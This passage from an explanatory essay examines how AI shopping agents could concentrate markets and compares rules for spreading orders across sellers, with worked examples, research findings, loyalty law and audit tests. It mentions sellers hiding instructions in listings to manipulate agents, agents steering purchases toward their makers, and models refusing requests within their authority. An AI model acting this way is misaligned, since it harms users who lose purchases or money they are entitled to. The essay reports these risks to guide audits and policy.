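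Open access would not help much if one assistant then handled most purchases, because producers would still depend on a single intermediary. Suppose the furniture maker that relies on a marketplace for 90% of its sales moves those sales to three assistants, with 30% each. It could then survive a two-thirds fall in sales through any one of them. But if all three ranked products alike and demoted it together, a fall of just over 22% in sales through each would close it. Since models often favour the same sources, three brands of assistant may offer less protection than they seem to.

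Buyers and sellers must also be able to switch easily. A shopper whose assistant has learned their tastes over several years may not want to switch unless they can take that history with them. Sellers have a similar problem with reviews. If the lamp maker's 2,000 reviews appear only on Amazon, an agent that visits the maker's own site may find a lower price but no evidence that anyone likes the lamp.

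## What an AI buyer should aim for

The obvious rule for an AI shopping agent is to buy from the seller it rates highest. Suppose 100 agents each place one order with one of four equally priced sellers, A, B, C and D, rated 4.8, 4.7, 4.7 and 4.6. Each seller needs 15 orders to survive. If every agent buys from the highest-rated seller, A gets all 100 orders and the other three close.

If seller *j* has rating *q*<sub>j</sub> and receives a share *x*<sub>j</sub> of orders, the mean rating is the sum of *x*<sub>j</sub>*q*<sub>j</sub> over all sellers. Always buying from the highest-rated seller maximises this mean. Other rules lower it to keep more sellers in the market. Agents could choose evenly among sellers rated within 0.1 of the best, or among all sellers. A platform that sees every order could instead guarantee each seller 15 orders and send the rest to A.

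| Rule | Orders for A, B, C, D | Sellers that survive | Mean rating | Largest loss to one buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the best | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.80 | 0 |
| Evenly, within 0.1 of the best | 34, 33, 33, 0 | 3 | 4.73 | 0.1 |
| Evenly, among all | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4.70 | 0.2 |
| 15 guaranteed, the rest to A | 55, 15, 15, 15 | 4 | 4.74 | 0.2 |

The guarantee keeps all four sellers and still gives buyers a better average than either way of choosing evenly, because it sends the weaker sellers no more orders than they need. But it works only if someone coordinates the orders. If each agent independently gave B a 15% chance, B would get 15 orders on average, but almost half the time it would get fewer than it needs.

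An AI buyer can also spread orders across too many sellers. If ten such sellers shared the 100 orders evenly, each would get ten and all would close.

A mean rating of 4.80 is the best result for a single round, but it doesn't account for how A might change its prices once it has no rivals, or for differences in buyers' tastes.

### Learning one buyer's tastes

D's rating of 4.6 might come from 20 buyers who would rate it 5.0 and 80 who would rate it 4.5. If everyone would rate A at 4.8, agents that knew their users' tastes would send the 20 to D and the 80 to A. The mean rises to 4.84, and D survives. Formally, such an agent maximises *v*<sub>ij</sub>, the value of seller *j* to buyer *i*, instead of the average rating *q*<sub>j</sub>.

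This is the easiest goal to defend because buyers give up nothing to get the variety. It also fits the Wayfair trial, where small sellers earned more under personalised rankings. But it only helps sellers that somebody prefers, so B and C still close in this example.

Learning *v*<sub>ij</sub> from a few purchases is difficult. Training a separate model for each person is expensive, and Reusens and colleagues point to a cheaper method, LoRe, which describes each person's preferences as a weighted mix of shared patterns. Such a mix may not fit someone with very unusual tastes well. If the agents recognise only 12 of D's 20 fans, D gets 12 orders and closes, and those 12 buyers lose the seller they like best.

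### Choosing at random among near-equals

A small gap in ratings may be due to chance. Suppose A and B each have 50 reviews, A's rating is 0.1 stars higher, and individual reviews vary with a standard deviation of one star. The standard error of the gap is then 0.2 stars, so with no other information there is about a 31% chance that B is the better seller. With 5,000 reviews each, the standard error falls to 0.02 and A is almost certainly better. A sensible tolerance would therefore depend on the number of reviews instead of staying fixed at 0.1.

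A buyer loses little by choosing at random among near-equal products, and can gain if crowding drives up the favourite's price, as it did in the freight simulation. But if A really was better and could serve everyone, a buyer would gain nothing today from choosing at random.

The rule also gives sellers less reason to improve. B gets 33 orders with a rating of 4.7 and would still get about 33 with 4.8. And sellers can game the rule easily. If C lists itself under three names, the agents choose among five listings and C's share rises from a third to 60%. To prevent this, an agent would have to know who owns each listing.

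### Trying new sellers

An agent that expects to shop again can treat a purchase partly as a test and aim for the highest total value across this purchase and later ones. Suppose a new seller has a 20% chance of deserving a rating of 4.95 and an 80% chance of deserving 4.5. Its expected rating is 4.59, so the buyer loses 0.21 on average by trying it instead of A. If one order reveals which rating the seller deserves, the buyer has a 20% chance of gaining 0.15 on every later order, an average gain of 0.03 per order. Seven more orders make up for the initial loss, so the trial makes sense for someone who buys coffee every month but not for someone replacing a dishwasher.

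If agents share what they learn, the same trial is also worth 0.03 to each of the other 99 buyers every time they order. But each buyer would rather someone else went first. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes this as a general problem in which people avoid the cost of exploring and rely on what others discover, so society may explore too little.

Video platforms have tested exploration on a large scale. Experiments that divide only the users often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. This is partly because both groups share one catalogue, so the control group also benefits when the exploring group discovers a good video. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users on a short-video platform that serves billions of people. For example, 5% of users explored 5% of the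 videos.

For the exploring group, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive responses, it lost this help and competed normally. The number of videos that then earned more than 100 further positive responses within a week rose by 119%. The numbers that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million within three months each rose by about half, so exploration produced more big hits as well as more modest successes.

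Su and colleagues also hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a similar two-month test of new and little-known posts. Viewers who could see these posts from only 10% of creators, instead of 70%, viewed about as many but finished fewer.

Hiding videos at random removes hits as well as obscure titles, so it does not show how much viewers value the videos that exploration finds. Su and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a six-week trial. When they changed the ranking to give uncertain videos more of a chance, the number of satisfied daily users rose.

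Careful targeting makes exploration less wasteful. A common method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each item from the evidence so far and shows the item with the highest draw. Engineers often start new items with an expected success rate of 50%, which is far too high if most items do badly. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026) sets this starting rate to control how often a new item beats the current favourite. In a trial on a system that picks thumbnails for millions of users, the new method raised the rate at which people went on to play and wasted fewer displays on poor thumbnails.

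*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that withholds a new video from people who will probably like it much less than its viewers so far. If a video satisfied 30 of its first 100 viewers, the filter excludes anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below about 21%. With the filter, the platform showed 20% fewer exploratory videos, yet the number of videos it could recommend grew by 10% and viewers were more satisfied with the new ones they saw.

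Since a bad purchase is worse for the user than a dull video, shopping agents should probably explore less than video platforms do, and mostly among cheap products that people buy often.

### Keeping a second supplier

A firm may want two suppliers even if one is clearly better, because it aims to minimise the price it pays plus the expected cost of a supply failure. Suppose a factory's supplier has a 5% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the factory had a backup supplier with the same 5% risk, independent of the first's, both would fail with probability 0.25% and the expected loss would fall to $2,500. The factory should pay up to $47,500 a year to keep the second supplier.

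Most of that benefit disappears if both suppliers depend on the same upstream plant. An agent therefore needs to know where suppliers get their parts, which a price comparison would not show. The second supplier also needs enough regular orders to stay open, so listing it as a backup is not enough.

Multiple sourcing usually justifies a second or third supplier, but not many more. Shippers in the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues ranked only three carriers, because in practice approaching each additional carrier takes time and coordination. Households have less reason to use several suppliers, since the late delivery of something like a lamp rarely does much harm.

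### Guaranteed exposure for every producer

Unlike the goals so far, a guarantee of minimum exposure for every producer may not serve the buyer. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators. One has broad appeal, one makes niche work that a third of the user groups love, and one makes poor work that nobody prefers. If the platform shows each group its favourite, the niche creator gets too little exposure and probably leaves. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum keeps the niche creator, but it also makes the platform show people the poor work.

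How much a guarantee lowers the mean rating depends on which sellers can claim it. If a fifth seller, rated 2.0, joins the original four and also gets 15 orders, the mean rating falls from 4.74 to 4.32. A seventh seller would make the guarantee impossible, since 100 orders can give only six sellers 15 each.

A minimum quality score and a time limit would help. The video platform's reserved slots effectively had both, since a video needed positive responses to succeed and stopped getting help once it had enough of them. Exploration should give a producer a chance to prove itself, not a permanent guarantee of support regardless of how it does.

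### Keeping the producers that users will need

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes keeping a producer in business only if that makes users better off in the long run. In one example, six users each make one request per round, and three producers each need two requests per round to stay. If the system always picks the best match for each user, the producers get three, two and one requests. The total benefit to users is 10.2 in the first round. The third producer then leaves, its only user gets nothing of value from the others, and the total falls to 8.2 in every later round.

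The system can avoid this by moving one user from the first producer to the second and one from the second to the third. Both users were almost indifferent, so each loses only 0.2. All three producers survive, and the total is 9.8 in every round.

In simplified form, the system solves this problem. Let *x*<sub>ij</sub> be the share of user *i*'s requests that go to producer *j*, *T*<sub>j</sub> the number of requests the producer needs, and *y*<sub>j</sub> a switch that is 1 if the system keeps the producer and 0 if it does not. With one request per user, the system maximises the sum of *v*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>ij</sub> over all users and producers, subject to three conditions:

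- For each user, the shares *x*<sub>ij</sub> add up to 1.
- No user's requests go to a producer that the system does not keep (*x*<sub>ij</sub> ≤ *y*<sub>j</sub>).
- Every producer it keeps gets enough requests (the sum of *x*<sub>ij</sub> over users is at least *T*<sub>j</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub>).

Finding the exact answer is impractical for a large catalogue, so Mladenov and colleagues let the switches take values between 0 and 1, solved that easier problem and rounded the result.

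The system maximises a total that includes only users' gains and losses. If everyone agreed on the ratings of the four sellers, it would send every order to A and let the others close. When D has 20 fans and the agents recognise 12 of them, it instead sends three more buyers to D. Those three lose 0.3 each, or 0.9 in total, but their orders keep D open for the 12 fans, who gain 0.2 each, or 2.4 in total, in every round.

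Mladenov and colleagues simulated markets with 50 producers and about 4,500 users. The table gives averages over five runs. A mismatch of 0 means everyone got exactly what they wanted.

| Users' tastes | Rule | Surviving producers | Average mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread over topics | Always the best match | 43.8 | 2.41 |
| Evenly spread over topics | Viability constraints | 48.0 | 1.23 |
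| Some topics popular, others niche | Always the best match | 34.4 | 5.68 |
| Some topics popular, others niche | Viability constraints | 42.0 | 3.40 |

In another set of simulations, each user received four recommendations at a time. When the system always picked the best matches, 12 of the 50 producers survived, compared with between 34 and 47 under the constraints. Users' total benefit was also about a third higher with the constraints. More producers survived when the later recommendations mattered less to users, because the system could then use the fourth recommendation to support a niche producer with little loss to the user. A shopping agent that buys one dishwasher makes only one choice, so if it picked a worse match to support a niche producer, its user would bear the full loss.

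The system did worse when it simply chose producers at random, favouring those that suited the user better, than when it always picked the best match. Spreading support too thinly can leave no producer with enough to survive, as with the ten sellers who got ten orders each.

These results assume that the system knows every user's tastes and every producer's threshold. Producers in the model cannot improve, change topic or bluff, and no new ones arrive. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) relaxed some of these assumptions by letting the numbers of viewers and producers grow or shrink. When a category had more producers, its best video was better, which attracted more viewers.

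They found that always picking the best match is the right policy if extra producers improve every category equally and at a steady rate. It can fail if some categories start weak but would become excellent with more producers. In simulations with invented data, a policy that accounted for future numbers of viewers and producers clearly beat it, and even random choice sometimes did too.

The advantage mostly vanished when Kiyohara and colleagues based viewers' tastes on data from a real video app. Always picking the best match beat random choice and did about as well as the look-ahead policy, while a blend of the two did slightly better than either. The study still simulated the growth of both populations. The reasoning behind viability constraints is sound, but we don't know how much they would help in a real market.

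### An agent's duty to its user

Even a large benefit to users as a group might not justify a loss to one of them. Mladenov and colleagues give a second example in which the best policy raises the total from 5.4 to 5.5 but leaves one user 0.8 below the best that user could have had. A person who hires an agent to find a good dishwasher has not agreed to accept such a loss for the benefit of other users.

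Variety also benefits all buyers, but no single buyer has a reason to give up quality to preserve it. Suppose that competition from B saves each of 100 buyers $2 a year. B needs 15 customers, each of whom gives up $5 worth of quality by not choosing A. Together the buyers save $200 and give up $75 worth of quality. But any one of the 15 could switch to A, gaining $5 and losing at most $2. An agent that served only its own user would switch, and if all 15 did so, B would close.

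Lawmakers are considering making shopping agents' loyalty to their users a legal duty. The AI AGENT Act would require these agents to follow their users' instructions and avoid self-dealing, and users could not waive these duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in July 2026, and it is before a Senate committee. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* also describes agents that would advocate only for their users' interests.

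Such a duty is mainly meant to stop agents from favouring their makers. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough, because users cannot see the options their agent rejected. They would also forbid makers from steering users towards the makers' own products or partners in ways that materially harm users. They propose starting with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, so ordinary shopping might be covered later.

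A strict duty of loyalty would still allow an agent to pursue most of the goals that serve the buyer, such as learning the buyer's tastes, choosing at random when it cannot tell two sellers apart and keeping a backup supplier. Exploration is harder to justify when the benefit goes to other people. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) designed a system that explores without knowingly giving anyone a worse expected result than they would get alone. For example, a buyer without an agent might choose B, rated 4.7, while an agent would know about A, rated 4.8. The agent could then try a new seller with an expected rating of 4.59 up to about 47% of the time and still match 4.7 on average. But the buyer would lose part of the benefit of having an agent and might reasonably object.

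#### Asking the user

The simplest reply to the loyalty objection is that users can agree to support variety. Someone might tell an agent to pay up to 3% more to buy from a small firm, and a loyal agent would do so. Users already have some of this power. In the Lightspeed audit, adding the word "independent" to a request more than doubled small retailers' share of recommendations.

Consent alone does not remove the temptation to let others pay, and buyers who agree to help a struggling seller must also coordinate. If 15 of the 100 buyers agree to help and all choose B, B survives. If they divide their orders equally among B, C and D, each seller gets five orders and all three close.

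Platforms could pay people to explore instead. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) proves that even a tiny budget can produce nearly optimal exploration, although a smaller budget requires more users. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) avoids payments by showing each user the results of only some earlier choices, so that different groups try different things. That might suit a review site, but an agent that hid relevant reviews from its own user would arguably be disloyal.

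Letting users set the amount of exploration would be more honest. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), such a control gave 300 simulated users more varied suggestions, but these were less relevant than those from ordinary methods. People who value variety in principle may turn the control down after a few bad purchases.

#### Setting rules for a whole platform

A marketplace could apply the same rule to all its buyers, which would stop some of them from leaving the sacrifice to others. It could also see all the orders and coordinate them. Some rules, such as showing which carriers have room, require no sacrifice. That rule helped shippers in the freight simulation.

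But a marketplace has its own interests, and showing a seller more prominently doesn't guarantee a sale. If the marketplace moves B to the top of the page, a loyal agent can still read the rest and buy from A. Buyers can also leave for a rival marketplace that always shows the best seller first.

Sellers would also try to exploit the rules. Supporting any seller close to failure gives sellers a reason to exaggerate their costs, and giving newcomers free trials encourages failed sellers to return under new names. A rule that gives every listed seller some orders would reward even those that no buyer would choose. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that some sellers may hide instructions in their listings to manipulate agents.

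#### Leaving it to public policy

Governments could support variety through grants, competition law or rules for public purchasing, and leave agents free to buy the best product. Taxpayers would then share the cost of variety. This approach fits a duty of loyalty best, because no agent would have to act against its user.

Officials would still have to decide which producers deserve help, and they could easily support weak ones. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the Italian firms that survived longer after winning public contracts did not become more productive. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, an article in The Regulatory Review, recommends that laws on shopping agents expire unless lawmakers renew them. The same condition would be sensible for producer support. The article also recommends an "off button" so that people can choose for themselves when a purchase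 has cultural or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott.

The most defensible default is for an agent to pursue the goals that benefit its user, and to accept a worse purchase for the sake of variety only if the user asks it to. Any larger subsidy for variety should come from a public rule that applies to every agent, because otherwise a company could build one into its agent and spend its users' money without their knowledge.

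### Which goals leave producers independent

A producer can survive under any of these rules and still depend on whoever sets them. A tolerance for near-equals and a guarantee of orders both make producers depend on the agent's maker instead of on a good ranking. If one company makes all 100 agents and cuts the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05, B and C each fall from 33 orders to none. If the company withdraws a guarantee of 15 orders, B closes.

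Viability constraints give the maker even more power, because the maker decides which producers are worth keeping. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) models a platform that makes these decisions to maximise its own revenue. The platform sends traffic only to creators above a certain level of ability and growth potential. It lets a smaller creator survive but holds their following below the size it could naturally reach.

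Learning users' tastes protects independence better, as long as users can take their preferences with them when they change agents, because D's 20 fans want D whichever agent they use. A summary from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), lists the freedom to change agents among the bill's aims.

Exploration also helps if the seller can keep the customers it wins. A trial order might lead someone to buy directly next time, provided the seller can contact that customer. Multiple sourcing makes the buyer less dependent on any one supplier, but it helps the suppliers less if the same agent chooses all of them.

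Separating recommendation from the marketplace could reduce dependence on both. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes letting several recommenders serve the same platform, so that users and producers need not accept a single company's goals. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that truly independent agents could be a counterweight to dominant platforms. Such agents would help producers only if they also made different choices.

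### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can test much of this without seeing an agent's code. It would send the agent realistic requests from many different people, change one thing at a time and record what the agent buys. Six measurements would cover the main risks:

- Cost to the user. The auditor compares each purchase with the best available option for that person, and reports the largest losses as well as the average. In the four-seller market, choosing evenly within 0.1 costs buyers 0.07 on average and 0.1 at most.
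- Steering. The auditor switches which of two similar products pays the agent's maker a commission. The agent's choices should not change.
- Access for new sellers. The auditor adds a good product with no reviews and counts how many requests it takes to win its first order, then relists a failed product under a new name to see whether that earns it another free trial.
- Duplicate listings. The auditor lists one seller under three names and checks whether its combined share grows.
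- Shocks from updates. The auditor repeats the same requests after each new version of the model and compares every seller's change in orders with the largest fall it could survive.
- Number of viable sellers. The auditor estimates how many sellers would get enough orders to cover their costs if everyone used the agent, and reports this alongside the HHI.

The first two partly overlap with existing work. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests whether agents act loyally in 47 scenarios, but cautions that the pass rates describe those scenarios and not agents in general. Some models refused requests that were within their authority. An agent could avoid disloyal purchases by refusing to buy anything, so an auditor should count unnecessary refusals as failures.

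To find out which sellers close, an auditor needs several years of real orders and sellers' accounts, because mock requests cannot reveal this. The AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep auditable records, which could supply the orders. For recommenders, *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a study of creators' earnings on Patreon, suggests using the platform audits that EU law already requires to check which kinds of creator the software favours.

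The auditor could test a new buying rule by introducing it in some product categories and not in others, then comparing how many sellers in each group are still in business three years later. A platform could test a recommender the same way.
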